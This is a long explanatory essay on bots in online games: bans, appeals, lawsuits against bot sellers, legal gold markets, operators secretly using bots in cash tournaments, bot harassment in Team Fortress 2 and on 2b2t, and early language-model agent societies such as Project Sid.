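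Operators of several current games allow appeals. *AION 2* players can ask customer support to review a restriction, and NCSOFT says it looks at each request individually. It also says that long sessions of repetitive play are not an offence. *Delta Force* offers a manual review. None of these companies' notices includes the number of successful appeals. That number would be an imperfect measure of mistakes, since some innocent players give up and some bot owners may appeal successfully.

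Harsher penalties do more harm when they are applied by mistake. *War Thunder*'s developer said it would publish the names of permanently banned players for two weeks, so a wrongly banned person could also be publicly named as a cheat. Under Garena's *Code of Conduct* for *Delta Force*, penalties apply to the account and not the person, and Garena will not restore an account whose owner lent it to a friend who cheated. This is easy to enforce and removes a common excuse, but the same principle would be unfair to someone whose account had been stolen.

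A milder first penalty gives innocent players some protection. CCP once had a three-strikes rule, then replaced it with a 30-day ban followed by a permanent one. By 2018 the first ban lasted only three days. An innocent player could tolerate that, but a farmer who earned $1 a day would lose only $3. *Tibia*'s permanent warning was a compromise, since a person wrongly banned once could return after a month but would have no protection against a second mistake.

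Operators also need evidence that they can show to others. *다중접속 온라인게임서비스 상 게임 봇(Bot)의 탐지 및 제재의 근거가 되는 운영정책의 편입통제* (정, 2016) discussed this from the position of a lawyer at a Korean game company. An operator has to properly make its bot rules part of its contract with the player and keep records that can prove what the player did.

People outside the company usually cannot see such records. In April 2026 NCSOFT filed a criminal complaint against a YouTuber who had accused it of ignoring bot users in *Lineage Classic* and punishing players who reported them. The company said its own data and a review by internal and outside experts had disproved these claims, according to Inven Global's *NC Takes Legal Action Against YouTuber 'Youngraegi' for Spreading False Information* (2026). NCSOFT may well be right, but players would find it easier to trust an operator that published its error rate than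 one that filed a criminal complaint against a critic.

### Suing the people who sell bots

Suing one bot user is rarely worth the expense, but a single seller may supply thousands of users. Blizzard's dispute with MDY Industries, the maker of Glider, was about how far Blizzard could use American law against a seller. Judge Callahan's 2010 opinion in *MDY v. Blizzard* addressed copyright, circumvention and contract separately.

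On copyright, Blizzard argued that playing the game copies its client into the computer's memory. Players needed a licence to make this copy, and the licence prohibited bots, so in Blizzard's view Glider users were making illegal copies and MDY was helping them. The court disagreed, treating the ban on bots as a promise in a contract. Breaking such a promise infringes copyright only if the player also does something the law reserves for the copyright owner, such as altering or distributing the work. Otherwise a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into copyright infringement by forbidding it in the licence.

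Blizzard won its circumvention claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits selling tools designed to get around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Blizzard's Warden program looked for bots on players' computers and could keep the bots' users out of the game. The court held that Warden controlled access to the live game world, though not to the code, pictures and sounds already stored on a player's disk. MDY had designed Glider to avoid Warden, so it was liable even though the players were not infringing copyright. Another federal appeals court had required a link to infringement, so a seller elsewhere in the country might have had a better chance.

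Blizzard claimed that MDY had wrongfully interfered with its contracts with players, and the court sent this claim back for trial because the two sides disputed the facts. The ruling gave operators a strong reason to have a program like Warden, since a written rule against bots was much less useful against a bot seller without such a program.

Blizzard relied on the same act against Bossland, a German company that sold bots for *World of Warcraft* and other Blizzard games. Bossland stopped defending the American case, and in 2017 a federal court in California awarded Blizzard more than $8 million by default, at the legal minimum of $200 for each sale. A default judgment is weak evidence of how strong Bossland's defence would have been. An American company may have trouble collecting such a sum from a seller abroad.

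In 2011 Jagex wrote directly to suspected bot users, offering to forgive them once and warning that it could otherwise seek $200 to $2,500 for each act. A player who had used a bot on 100 days might have feared a bill of $20,000 or more, which is far worse than losing an account. The threat was frightening only to people Jagex could identify and sue.

Jagex also spent two years suing Mark and Eric Snellman, who sold a *RuneScape* bot called iBot. Jagex announced that it had won on every count. The Snellmans had to pay an undisclosed sum, hand over their websites, code and customer records, and stop making bots. Any breach would cost them at least $1 million. Jagex put its own costs at seven figures, Engadget reported.

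The Snellmans said in their statement that they had been unable to repair iBot since the week of ClusterFlutterer. The software update had therefore disabled the bot before the lawsuit ended. The lawsuit added a lasting ban on the sellers and produced a list of people who had written and sold scripts for iBot. But this kind of case is much harder to bring against a farm that writes its own bots, because the farm has no customers or public website.

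### South Korea's criminal rules

In South Korea, some of this conduct is a crime. The Game Industry Promotion Act prohibits running a business that exchanges certain kinds of game currency for money, and a decree under the act extends this to currency made through abnormal use of a game, such as with a bot. But in 2009 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two people who had traded currency from *Lineage*, which players earned mainly through effort and not by gambling. Whether a sale is legal can therefore depend on how someone obtained the currency, which a buyer has almost no way of knowing.

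A later amendment, aimed at bot makers and sellers, prohibits distributing software that the operator has not approved, or making it for distribution, if the purpose is to interfere with the normal running of a game. Using a bot is not an offence under the amendment, although prosecutors may be able to charge users under more general laws, such as the one against obstructing a business.

NCSOFT has also tried to have users prosecuted. In December 2025 it filed criminal complaints against five people over macros in *AION 2*, and it later filed complaints against seven more. Inven Global's *NCSOFT Moves Forward With Second Round of Legal Action* reported that the company accused the second group of repeatedly using forbidden programs and disrupting the game, including by selling accounts. A complaint is only a request for a police investigation, so it is not evidence of guilt.

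Twelve people is very few for a game in which NCSOFT restricts accounts by the thousand. A criminal record is much worse than a ban, and might deter a farmer who lives in South Korea and uses a real name. It would be much less of a threat to a farmer abroad or one using accounts in other people's names.

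## Legal markets and permitted automation, 2007 to 2026

Bans and lawsuits do not change people's reasons for running bots. Some operators instead changed their games' rules to make gold harder to sell, to sell it legally, or to give all players the automation that only cheaters had before.

### RuneScape without free trade

In December 2007, Jagex tried to stop gold farmers from delivering gold to customers in *RuneScape* by blocking any trade in which one side gained much more than it gave. According to Engadget's *RuneScape's wilderness PvP and free trade have returned* (2011), Jagex also limited the stakes in duels and stopped players from attacking each other in the Wilderness.

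Each rule blocked a different way of delivering gold. Suppose a customer had paid a website for 10 million gold. The farmer could no longer give the customer the gold or trade it for a worthless rock, because both exchanges were too lopsided. The farmer also couldn't overpay for the rock on the Grand Exchange, which accepted only prices within set limits. Before the change, the farmer could have staked the gold on a duel and lost on purpose, or carried it into the Wilderness, where the customer could kill the farmer's character and take it. If the rules let a farmer pass on only 5,000 gold at a time, this order would take 2,000 transfers.

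Bots could still collect gold under these rules, and a farmer could still sell a whole account with the gold in it. The rules also stopped friends from giving each other expensive presents, and players lost the old Wilderness, which Engadget called "a place for gang warfare". Jagex offered separate servers and minigames for fighting, but many players wanted the old Wilderness back.

Koster (2007) had discussed a similar proposal from a blogger who wanted to end gold selling by blocking one-sided trades. Koster replied that a designer would have to remove all trade, healing, grouping and every other way for one player to help another. That is true if the aim is to stop every sale, because players can charge for any kind of help. But an operator that only wants to make farming unprofitable can remove far less.

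Heeks recorded a rise in *RuneScape* prices after the change, which is some evidence that farming declined, but Jagex had also changed how the market set prices. The effect on subscriptions is hard to judge even with good figures, because a farmer who gave up and a player who left in protest would both count as a lost member.

Players kept asking for free trade, and on 24 December 2010 Jagex opened a vote on it. Jagex's *Wilderness and Free Trade Referendum* offered unrestricted trade, unlimited stakes in duels and a Grand Exchange without price limits. More than 1.2 million votes came in, and RuneScape Wiki's *Wilderness and Free Trade Vote* gives the result as 91% in favour, 7% against and 2% indifferent. People voted by logging in to their accounts, so farmers could vote too, but they would have had to cast about a million of the votes to change the result.

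Jagex restored free trade on 1 February 2011. According to the wiki, it proposed the change because it had become better at fighting bots and account theft. That confidence looks premature, since Jagex had to rebuild its client that October to stop bots. Free trade had probably brought more bots back, but showing how many would require counts from before and after the change.

A narrower restriction affected far fewer people. In *Anti-Gold-Farming Measures*, an undated notice, Jagex wrote that most gold farming happened in the free version of the game, where farmers used disposable accounts. It therefore limited how much new free accounts could give away, and expected this to make them a hundred times less effective for farming. If so, a farmer would need 100 accounts to move as much gold as one had before, and at 10 cents an account the cost would rise from 10 cents to $10. Established players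 could trade as usual, but new free players might have to wait before giving gifts to friends.

### Selling game time for gold

Other operators let players buy gold legally from each other. *EVE Online* does this with an item called PLEX, *RuneScape* with Bonds, and *World of Warcraft* with the WoW Token. All three work in much the same way:

1. A player who wants gold buys the item from the operator with real money.
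2. That player sells it inside the game to someone who has gold to spare.
3. The buyer exchanges it for game time.

Suppose a player buys the item for $8 and sells it for 5 million gold. The seller has in effect bought gold at $1.60 per million, the buyer gets membership with gold earned by playing, and the operator keeps the $8. The exchange creates no gold, because the 5 million was already in the game. If the seller would otherwise have bought gold from a bot farm, the farm has lost a sale.

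Players set the gold price of PLEX and Bonds by trading with each other. Blizzard sets the price of the WoW Token and adjusts it to demand, and players who buy one with gold cannot resell it. Mod MMG announced Bonds in *An Important Message from Mod MMG*, telling players that they could also exchange them for RuneCoins or spins and promising a game "free of bots and gold farmers".

The official price puts a ceiling on the black-market price. Nobody who can safely buy gold at $1.60 a million has a reason to pay a farmer that much and risk a ban. If customers want a 25% discount for the risk, the farmer can charge at most $1.20. In general, farming still pays if

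cost per million < official price × (1 − discount).

If gold sells for $1.20 a million, a farm with hired workers might not be able to produce it for less than that, while a bot farm that spends 40 cents a million still makes a profit of 80 cents. An official exchange may therefore drive out human farmers before it drives out bots, as falling gold prices did earlier.

Farmers can also use the exchange themselves. In this example, a farmer can pay for a bot's membership with 5 million gold, which would have sold for only $6 on the black market, instead of paying $8 in cash. The operator still earns the full $8 for that membership, from whoever first bought the item.

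Jagex and CCP were still banning bots years after introducing Bonds and PLEX, but these exchanges may have reduced the number of bots. To measure the effect, an operator would need the black-market price and an estimate of the number of bots both before and after the launch.

### Diablo III's auction house

PLEX, Bonds and the WoW Token do not let players turn gold into cash. In 2012, however, Blizzard opened an auction house in *Diablo III*, an action game in which players kill monsters for better equipment. Players could sell items to each other for real money and have the proceeds paid out, and Blizzard took a fee. Blizzard closed the auction house in March 2014, saying that it undermined the point of the game.

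Suppose a player finds a particular sword once in 100 hours on average. If 10,000 people are playing, they find 100 of these swords an hour, and anyone can buy one in the game's market within minutes. Buying is so much faster than hunting that killing monsters starts to feel like a waste of time. Bots make this worse by adding to the supply, and if the market pays cash, their owners can sell there without running an outside website.

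Blizzard closed the game's separate auction house for gold at the same time, which suggests that the ease of buying equipment was a large part of the problem, whichever currency people paid in. Games with an official exchange have a milder form of the same problem, because players can buy gold and spend it on equipment.

### Automation that everyone can use

Another approach is to build automation into the game. *Star Wars Galaxies*, an MMO that Koster helped design, had machines called harvesters that gathered resources while their owners were away. A reader who commented on Koster's history of botting recalled that harvesters needed fuel, had limited capacity and probably wore out. The reader thought a game should allow bots that are available to every player, depend on things players have to obtain in the game, and fit its fictional world.

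These limits give the designer control they would not have over an outside bot. If a harvester gathers 10 units an hour and holds 240, it stops after a day unless its owner empties it, so leaving it for a week yields no more than leaving it for a day. Fuel and repairs can also remove money or materials from the game's economy.

*EVE Online* automated skill training. A character learns a skill over a fixed period of real time, whether or not its owner is playing. Another of Koster's readers pointed out that a bot cannot speed this up, because it does not depend on anything the player does. Players still had a reason to automate other activities, however, because they had to earn money to buy ships. The bots that CCP banned in 2009 were mining asteroids.

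Some mobile MMOs go further and let players press a button to make their characters fight monsters automatically. This is fairer than letting only rule-breakers automate, but it can create far more gold than bots do. In the earlier example, 10,000 people playing for two hours a day created 2 million gold. If auto-play keeps their characters hunting for 20 hours, they create 20 million, and the extra 18 million is eighteen times what the 500 bots added. The designer then has to cut hourly earnings or limit auto-play. If earnings fall, someone who plays by hand for two hours earns very little. Auto-play doesn't stop farmers, since they can run it on hundreds of accounts, and it makes them harder to find, as NCSOFT's reviewers discovered.

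*EVE Frontier*, a newer space game from CCP, lets players program structures such as storage units, gates and turrets. A player could write code for a gate that opens only to allies, or to anyone who pays. Some people enjoy this kind of programming for its own sake. One of Koster's readers got bored with *World of Warcraft* around level 30, then found that writing scripts to reduce fighting to one button was "80% of the fun". A programmed gate is also easier for other players to accept than a bot disguised as a character, because they can tell that it is a machine and that somebody owns it.

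### Whether a task worth automating is badly designed

Many players and designers think that bots reveal a fault in the game. *What do bots tell us about MMORPG design?*, a community member's post on Game Developer, argued that people use bots when a task is dull, the reward is valuable and the effort required seems unfair. Designers can therefore discourage bots by making the task fun, matching the effort to the reward, or making the task useless.

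The post gave examples of each. A designer could replace a 10% chance of treasure from every monster with one formidable monster in ten that always carries it, so players would have no reason to kill the other nine. *Guild Wars* had a low maximum level, which players reached without much repetition. A character could also train while its owner slept, out of sight of other players, so it would not take monsters from them. The author hoped that more interactive fights would defeat bots by requiring image recognition, which AI can now do easily.

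This argument works best for people who automate their own characters. Farmers sell what they collect, so they will automate an enjoyable task as readily as a dull one. Some players also cheat at enjoyable tasks, such as aiming in a shooting game, because they want to win. An operator that charges by the month can also profit from the time a task takes. Another of Koster's readers observed that someone who automates the dull parts might finish a game in six months instead of a year, and pay half as much.

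The main objection is that effort gives a reward its meaning. One reader compared using a bot to buying a war veteran's medals in a second-hand shop and claiming the benefits. Another replied that veterans had served for reasons other than the medal, whereas players repeat a dull task only for its reward. That reader thought people who obeyed the rule against bots were offended that others got the reward by breaking it. If the rules allowed bots, a person who chose not to use one would have no reason to feel cheated.

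The same reader still saw two problems with allowing bots. People who are not at the keyboard do not grow attached to a game, so they may leave sooner. Bots are also more efficient, so everyone else would feel stupid for playing by hand and would soon use one too. The reader thought the designer might as well add an "easy button" at that point.

Both sides are right about different rewards. A rare mount that takes 200 hours to earn impresses people only if they believe its owner spent those hours, so automation reduces its value for everyone who has one. A stack of iron ore is just as useful whether a player or a bot mined it. It would therefore make sense to automate gathering materials but keep bots away from rewards that players use to show what they have done.

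### Operators that run bots of their own

Computer opponents are as old as video games. NYU JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, noted that these opponents let new players try out tactics without being harassed. Epic Games announced in 2019 that it was adding bots to matches in *Fortnite*, a shooting game, and that players would meet fewer bots as their skills improved. But some operators have passed bots off as people, including in games played for money.

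In mobile cash tournaments, people pay an entry fee to compete at games such as solitaire or bingo, and the best players win prizes. A new company may struggle to find enough opponents of similar skill at all hours, and bots can fill the empty places. They also give the company a financial stake in who wins. Suppose two people pay $1 each and the winner gets $1.80, so the company makes 10 cents per person. If it replaces one of them with a bot that wins half its games, it still makes an average of 10 cents from the remaining person, because it gains $1 when that person loses and loses 80 cents when that person wins. If the company raises the bot's win rate to 60%, its average gain rises to 28 cents.

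Players accuse AviaGames, the Californian company behind the Pocket7Games app, of controlling games in this way. The players' lawyers, Logan, Tripolitsiotis and colleagues (2024), in *First Amended Class Action Complaint & Demand for Jury Trial*, cited internal documents that named more than ten kinds of bot, including "COMFORT_ROBOT" and "SHARK_ROBOT". Staff allegedly called bots "guides" and "cucumbers". The lawyers also claimed that the company adjusted its bots' win rates according to how much money it needed.

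Much of this evidence came from a patent case that Skillz, a competitor, brought against AviaGames. A jury awarded Skillz $42.9 million in February 2024. Esports Legal News' *Skillz secures USD 42.9 million victory in patent infringement case against AviaGames* (2024) reported that AviaGames had also received a grand-jury subpoena. Neither the verdict nor the subpoena is a finding that AviaGames cheated players, and its chief executive, Vickie Chen, has denied using bots.

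The players sued in 2023, and the two sides then spent years disputing whether the case belonged in court or, as AviaGames wanted, in private arbitration under its terms of use. According to *Brief in Opposition* (Tripolitsiotis, Cox and colleagues, 2026), those terms sorted related claims into groups of 20 and made each group wait until the previous one was finished. With 1,000 claims, the last group would have waited for 49 others. The district court refused to enforce the terms, partly because of the delay, and an appeals court agreed in August 2025. The Supreme Court then declined to review the decision, according to Androvett's *SCOTUS Denies AviaGames Certiorari on Arbitration Issues*, a press release from the players' side. This returned the case to the district court in California, where the players still have to prove their claims.

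Papaya Gaming, the Israeli company that makes *Solitaire Cash*, did not dispute that it used bots from 2019 until at least November 2023, according to *Skillz Platform Inc. v. Papaya Gaming, Ltd* (Cote, 2025). That ruling sent the case against Papaya to trial. Papaya's "liquidity bots" filled places so that tournaments would finish quickly. Its "tailored bots" took every place except one and controlled their own scores, so that the only human player finished where Papaya wanted.

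DWO's *Skillz v. Papaya*, a law firm's summary of the final judgment, reports that more than 13 million of the participants between 2021 and 2024 were bots, compared with about 11 million people. Bots played in roughly 90% of cash tournaments in early 2021 and in about half in late 2023. Papaya argued that it earned less from tournaments with bots, because bots do not pay entry fees. That may be true of a single tournament, but the company could give a win to someone on a losing streak, who might then stay and pay to enter many more.

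In April 2026, a jury awarded Skillz $420 million in damages for Papaya's false advertising. In July, Judge Denise Cote awarded Skillz $719 million of Papaya's profits, which it could take instead of the damages. Papaya said it was considering an appeal, and it has begun insolvency proceedings in Israel. Mobilegamer.biz's *US court blocks Papaya from moving money out of the US* (2026) reported that a US bankruptcy court restricted Papaya's payments in October after finding that the company had moved more than $70 million to Israel in the months before the trial.

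Players stand to get far less than Skillz. ClassAction.org's *$15M Papaya Gaming Settlement Ends Class Action Over Alleged Use of Bots* described a settlement due for a final court hearing in March 2026. Divided equally among 11 million people, $15 million would be about $1.36 each before legal fees. Skillz has faced similar accusations. Tushnet's *consumers face more skepticism than competitor in online gaming case* (2026) reported that a court dismissed a suit by Skillz players in July 2026. The court found it plausible that promises such as "no bots guaranteed" were false, but the players had not adequately alleged that they relied on those promises or lost money as a result.

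### Disclosure and trust

The Papaya judgment concerned what the company told people, including descriptions of its tournaments as fair contests of skill and more than 200 assurances to customers that it did not use bots. It does not prohibit computer opponents. *Skillz v. Papaya Gaming*, advice from the law firm Perkins Coie, recommends that companies state whether and when artificial players may take part, and that they not use them to gain a financial interest in the result. It also warns that hidden bots could turn a game of skill into illegal gambling, because the outcome then depends on something the player cannot influence. Skillz had made that argument, but its claims at trial were about deception.

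A company can disclose bots in its terms of use, which few people read, or label each one during the match. A label is much more useful to players but may cost the company more. In a survey for Skillz, 66.8% of respondents said they would stop playing Papaya's games if they learned that some opponents were bots. People do not always do what they say in surveys, and Skillz had an interest in the answer, but even if only half as many quit, a company would have a strong reason to keep its bots secret.

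MMO operators have different incentives, because most of their income does not depend on who wins a fight, and bots that empty hunting grounds can cost them customers. But they also earn money from bots through farmers' memberships and the game time that farmers buy with gold. Operators do not always put this income first, as Jagex showed in 2011 when it was willing to give up 150,000 paid accounts. Still, the income is a reason to look for evidence of an operator's policing beyond its own announcements.

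Some of Papaya's customers suspected bots for years, but they could not get the company's internal records. Papaya denied it, removed posts about bots from its Facebook group and closed the accounts of two people who had raised the subject. Skillz had the money to sue and obtained the records through its lawsuit.

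## Bots used to harass other players, 2018 to 2024

Unlike gold farmers, the people who filled *Team Fortress 2* with bots seem to have wanted mainly to spoil the game, and no change to its economy would have removed that motive. Valve released the shooting game in 2007 and made it free in 2011. It is not an MMO, and Valve's servers put strangers together for short public matches between two teams of up to 12.

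### Snipers in public matches

The Sniper, a character in Team Fortress 2, can kill with a single shot to the head. The shot is hard for a person to aim, but the bots aimed automatically and killed almost anyone they could see. They also flooded the text and voice chat. Windows Central's *Enough is enough* dates the crisis to late 2019. PC Gamer's *Team Fortress 2's player count doubles after fan pressure* dates the start of the trouble to 2017, when Valve stepped back from major work on the game, and its acute phase to around 2020.

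That year Valve fixed one problem after another without getting rid of the bots. In April, "lag bots" crashed the server whenever players tried to vote them out, as PC Gamer's *Team Fortress 2 is under attack by bots* reported. An update soon stopped the crashes, but new bots then filled the chat with racist abuse. Valve released another update in June, but the bots were back in large numbers by Halloween, according to PC Gamer's *Team Fortress 2 is the busiest it's ever been*.

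Valve also limited what free accounts could say in chat, a measure that MMOBomb's *Bots Infest Team Fortess 2* described as mostly ineffective. Some players sent in their own bots, which shot only the malicious ones. People had hunted Barney bots themselves in the 1990s, but each of these hunter bots took a place in the match that a human player could have had.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many matches the bots spoiled. TheGamer wrote in 2022 that some matches had more bots than people. A reporter for Kotaku (2022) played one match and noticed no bots, although a reporter from IGN had met them. Both experiences are plausible, because if bots were in 30% of matches, for example, someone who played only one would have a 70% chance of meeting none.

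Some of the bots' owners did want money. VideoGamer's *Slander, extortion and doxxing* described a website that rented out bots and sold "immunity", a promise that the bots would leave a paying player alone. The owners also threatened the YouTuber SpikeyMikey with more bots unless he handed over a hat worth several hundred dollars. How much they earned is unknown, but the income came from disrupting games, so Valve could not have cut it off by taxing trades or making items less valuable.

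### How seven accounts take over a team

Players could remove a cheat by calling a vote to kick, in which only the target's team votes. On a team of 12, seven accounts that always vote together win every simple majority, so they can remove the other five players one at a time and protect each other from removal. The bots did this, using a feature meant to protect players against them. Since 2017, a player voted out of a public match cannot rejoin it for several hours, so the rule also kept the bots' victims out.

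Raising the vote threshold doesn't solve the problem, because it makes kicks harder for bots to pass but easier for them to block. According to Team Fortress Wiki's *Voting*, the game by default requires 60% of a team to vote yes, or eight players out of 12, though Valve may have used another setting on its own servers. If a team has *n* members and a kick needs *k* yes votes, *k* bots can remove anybody, and *n* − *k* + 1 bots can block any removal by voting no.

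| Yes votes needed, team of 12 | Bots needed to remove a person | Bots needed to protect a bot |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 |

The last two columns always add up to 13, so anything that makes it harder for bots to kick people also makes bots harder to kick.

Bots can often block a vote to remove them with fewer accounts than this, because people don't always vote. With three bots on the team and a threshold of eight votes, the nine humans have enough votes to remove a bot, but the vote fails if two of them are too busy playing to press the key. Some bots also took the names of innocent teammates, as PC Gamer's *Team Fortress 2 update fixes ancient bugs* (2022) noted, so that people hesitated or voted against the wrong player.

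Valve changed the voting rules several times. According to Team Fortress Wiki's *June 22, 2021 Patch*, players who joined a match late now had to wait five minutes before calling a vote. The patch also blocked name changes during public matches and added each player's connection time to the voting menu. A year later, Valve's *Product Update* (2022) allowed both teams to hold kick votes at the same time, so bots on one team could no longer hold up a vote on the other. It also closed a loophole that still let players change names and another that let them clear the chat.

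The changes to names and the menu made bots easier to recognise, which helps as long as people have enough votes to remove them. The waiting period was weaker because it restricted who could call a vote but not who could vote. A group of seven bots needed only one member that had been in the match for five minutes to call one. A person who joined a match full of bots also had to wait five minutes.

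None of these changes addressed the bots' main advantage, which was that accounts were free. If each account cost $20, the seven accounts needed for a majority on one team would cost $140, and the owner would risk losing it all in the next ban. Votes show what a community wants only if each person has about one vote, and in a free game one person can get seven by taking the time to set up the accounts.

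Player reports have the same weakness. If an operator automatically suspends an account after ten complaints from different players, anyone with ten accounts can get any player suspended. *RuneScape* players had accused bot owners of getting them banned in roughly this way. *Challenges of Securing Massively Multiplayer Online Games* warns that malicious reports are especially dangerous where the security team relies too much on automated systems, and that wrongly banned players may leave for good. A program can keep filing reports indefinitely, but honest players may stop if they think nobody acts on them. One study of reporting systems has that complaint as its title, *I Don't Have Faith in the Developers to Use My Feedback* (2026).

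An operator could count reports only from accounts with a long and clean record, which would make false reports harder to produce but also give new players less of a say. Servers run by players relied on moderators instead. PC Gamer reported in 2020 that these servers were largely free of the bots. Kotaku thought they were just as vulnerable in principle, though possibly better moderated. A moderator can remove ten bots without having to outvote them, but only while present, and many players felt that Valve should provide moderators on its own servers.

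### The campaigns of 2022 and 2024

In May 2022, players organised a campaign under the hashtag #SaveTF2 and sent games journalists hundreds of identically worded emails. Valve replied on Twitter that it could see how large the problem was and was working on it. This was the account's first such message in two years, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve finally respond to Team Fortress 2’s bot problem*. After the June update, Windows Central's writer, who had played the game for nearly 15 years, thought matches improved considerably for a while, then became as bad as before or worse.

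Players tried again on 3 June 2024, this time with a petition and the hashtag #FixTF2. GosuGamers counted 26,568 recent negative reviews on Steam, Valve's online shop. These reviews lowered the game's recent rating to "Mostly Negative". The petition collected more than 340,000 signatures, which the organisers delivered to Valve's headquarters in a book of over 600 pages.

Valve had already acted by then. On 27 June, about 16,000 bots vanished from the game at once, according to estimates based on its public player count. That was enough bots to form a majority of seven on nearly 2,300 teams, although some may have been collecting items instead of shooting people. A YouTuber who knew where to look for bots took 20 minutes to find one, which was spinning on the spot.

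PC Gamer reported in a headline that the number of players had doubled, from just over 60,000 on the day of the bans to about 145,000 some days later. The increase is probably exaggerated. Earlier that month, Windows Central had put the usual average at 80,000 to 100,000, so 60,000 may have been unusually low. The count also includes any bots still playing.

Valve did not explain what it had changed, but PCGamesN reported that the company was now closing some accounts within hours. The speed of these bans may have mattered more than the size of the first wave. The formula for deterring farmers also applies to griefers if we replace earnings with enjoyment, so when accounts cost almost nothing, the daily chance of a ban has to be very high. A bot banned after two hours may still spoil a few matches, but its owner then has to set up another.

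Valve also published a page for banned players, where it answers "No" to every request, including those from people who were not using their accounts at the time. A wrongly banned player loses all the items in the account, which can be worth hundreds of dollars in this game, while the owner of a free bot loses almost nothing.

Aftermath's *You Can Finally Play Team Fortress 2 Again (For Now)* described a writer's first normal public matches in years. When one player asked whether the bots were gone, several others independently replied, "For now." In September 2024, the campaign's own website, Save.TF's *#SaveTF2*, reported that the game had been almost free of cheating bots for more than two months, the longest such period since the crisis began. The organisers had good reason to complain if bots were still a problem.

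On the evening of 7 November 2026, players filled the game's Reddit forum with posts about a second wave of bots in public matches, as GameBrief's *Is TF2 Worth Playing in 2026?* (2026) reported the next day. It is too early to tell how serious this wave is. Steam reviews from the previous 30 days were still 90% positive, but most came before the posts.

### Attacks on the bots' critics

Some bot owners harassed people outside the game as well. In 2022 a player known as megascatterbomb began recording cheaters he had encountered, and his list grew into a public database. After the database became better known, bot owners found his personal details and faked screenshots to accuse him of serious crimes. They also trained an AI model on his YouTube videos and had bots shout abuse in his voice during matches, as 404 Media's *'Team Fortress 2' Botters Use AI Voice to Defame Critic* reported. Then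 someone sent a bomb threat to his university in his name, and two police officers came to his house.

Other players joined a match and found bots posting their personal information in the chat, possibly in dozens of matches at once. Bots also used SpikeyMikey's name and picture while posting links to his channel, so that people would blame him for the spam. Even if Valve banned every account involved, the information would still be public. Most of these reports come from the victims, and it is hard for outsiders to establish who sent a particular threat, but several victims describe similar methods.

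The database also includes people who are friends with two or more known cheaters, so it can list innocent players alongside cheaters.

### Where players were on 2b2t

Bots can also do harm without anyone noticing them. 2b2t, a server for the building game *Minecraft* that opened in December 2010, has almost no rules. Players routinely cheat and destroy each other's buildings, so those who want their work to last build far from the centre of the map and tell few others the location.

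Distance protects them because searching is slow. Suppose a base is visible from 100 blocks away and lies somewhere in a square 200,000 blocks wide. A person walking 5 blocks a second checks a strip 200 blocks wide, or 1,000 square blocks a second, and would need about 463 days of constant walking to cover the square. Someone at the centre who knows that the base is 100,000 blocks away, and in which direction, can walk there in under six hours.

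From about 2018 to 2021, a small group of players used a flaw in the server's software to locate other players. A few bot accounts collected positions from across the game world, day and night. A single position means little, since the player may only be passing through, but a player who keeps appearing in the same remote place probably has a base there. Two players who keep appearing there are probably friends.

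Players lost buildings and items they had spent months or years building and collecting. They had no way to know how the raiders had found their bases, so they could easily suspect a friend who knew the location. Fixing the flaw in 2021 stopped new recording, but the group still had its existing records, so anyone who wanted to be safe again had to abandon their base and start elsewhere.

Much of this history comes from the people who did the tracking and from other players, and there is no independent count of the bases destroyed. But the general method is not in doubt. It worked with very few accounts, so making accounts expensive would have done little for people hiding on 2b2t, though it would protect a vote. Cobot's makers had limited what their bot recorded and let people opt out, but the players on 2b2t did not know they were being tracked.

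### Why people grief, and what automation makes cheaper

Most research on griefing concerns people who did it by hand. *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* (2014) reviewed earlier studies, some of which separated griefing from "greed play", where a player harms others to win. The boundary depends on each game's customs, and some griefers don't consider what they do griefing. One study found that players who enjoyed being anonymous also tended to be drawn to griefing and the feeling of power it gave them. Thewhat, a critic of the *Team Fortress 2* bots, also attributed their owners' behavior to this feeling of power, arguing that people who only wanted a reaction would have had enough after five years. No researcher appears to have interviewed the owners.

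*Play Across Boundaries* (2024) asked Japanese players about times when they had enjoyed harmful or destructive play, and 48 of 59 explained why. Most said that the game called for it. Others wanted amusement, an escape or a chance to do something normally forbidden, and some were bored, wanted revenge or had seen others do it in videos. When other people were involved, they always included friends, family or acquaintances, so these answers are weaker evidence about people who attack strangers for years.

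Automation helps with some of these motives much more than others. A person who griefs for three hours a day can spoil one match at a time. Fifty bots running all day spend 1,200 hours in matches, 400 times as many, which suits someone who wants power over many people. Revenge also becomes easier, because bots can follow one critic from match to match without breaks. Someone who is just copying a video can rent a bot instead of learning to write one.

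A bored player gains less from a bot that plays alone, because it leaves its owner with nothing to do. But the owner may enjoy building the bot and getting it past Valve's defences, as one of Koster's readers enjoyed writing scripts. If so, a new defence could give some owners another puzzle to solve, and a game's operator would do better to make the work tedious, for example by closing accounts so quickly that owners spend most of their time creating new ones.

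Both games were unusually exposed because *Team Fortress 2* was free and old, and its operator paid it little attention for years, while 2b2t allowed nearly everything. In *Achievement Unlocked*, Schneider, Kallenborn and colleagues (2026) looked more widely at crimes against players, using 57 survey responses, interviews with two victims and 2,574 public posts about incidents on several gaming platforms. They found that researchers had given the subject little systematic attention. The posts cannot show what share of players such attacks affect, because people who have had no trouble rarely post.

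## Societies of language-model agents on game servers, 2023 to 2026

People had to script nearly all of the *Team Fortress 2* bots' actions in advance, including aiming, voting and spamming the chat. A language-model agent works out its own steps towards its owner's goal, even in situations the owner didn't foresee.

Language-model agents can fail in a way that scripted bots rarely did, by saying something plausible that has nothing to do with what their character is doing. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent, Bob, that asks another agent, Abby, for a pickaxe. The part of Abby's program that handles speech replies "Sure thing!", while the part that controls its actions sends it off to explore. Bob then tries to mine with a pickaxe it does not have.

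### How Project Sid's agents worked

Project Sid was the first large experiment of this kind. The company Altera ran its agents in *Minecraft*, with no human players. The biggest earlier experiments, such as the small town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues simulated in 2023, had 25 to 50 agents. Altera tried more than 1,000, but this overloaded the server and some agents occasionally stopped responding, so the published results come from groups of up to 500.

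Altera called its design PIANO, for Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration. Each agent had ten modules, including ones for memory, goals, talking and carrying out actions. They ran at the same time and at different speeds, so an agent could react to a threat while a slower module was still planning. To keep speech and action consistent, the design worked in three steps:

1. Every module reads from and writes to a shared record of the agent's state.
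2. A bottleneck passes a small part of that record to a module called the Cognitive Controller.
3. The controller makes one high-level decision and sends it to the other modules, including the one that talks.

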